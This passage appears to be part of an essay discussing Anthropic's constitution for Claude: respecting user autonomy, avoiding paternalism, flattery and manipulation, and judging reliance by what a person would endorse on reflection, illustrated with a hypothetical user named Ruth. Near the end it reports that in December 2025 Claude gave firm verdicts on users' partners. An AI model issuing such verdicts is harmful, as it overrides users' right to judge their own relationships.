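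Anthropic's published guidance for Claude, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), takes a similar approach by asking Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude can raise concerns about how a user wants something done, but it should generally respect the user's wishes. It should also care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. *Claude's Constitution* treats flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as harmful, and moralising as disrespectful. It mostly relies on Claude's judgement instead of strict rules, and warns that Claude may not always behave as intended.

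They also consider reliance on Claude acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can just supply it. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

This test is harder to apply if Ruth asks Claude every evening whether she treated her patients well. She might regret having taken such questions to a machine if she spends the next ten years in the parish, but be glad she had somebody to argue with if she spends them reading and arguing. Carlsmith, one of the two lead authors, had argued in 2021 that there may be no uniquely correct way for a person to reflect. If Ruth's possible later selves would disagree about relying on Claude, it is safer for Claude to give her facts and arguments on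 several sides, then ask what she thinks.

Claude has not always done this. In December 2025, for example, it gave firm verdicts on users' partners. Anthropic published these rules the following month, so those verdicts don't show whether the rules have changed Claude's behavior.
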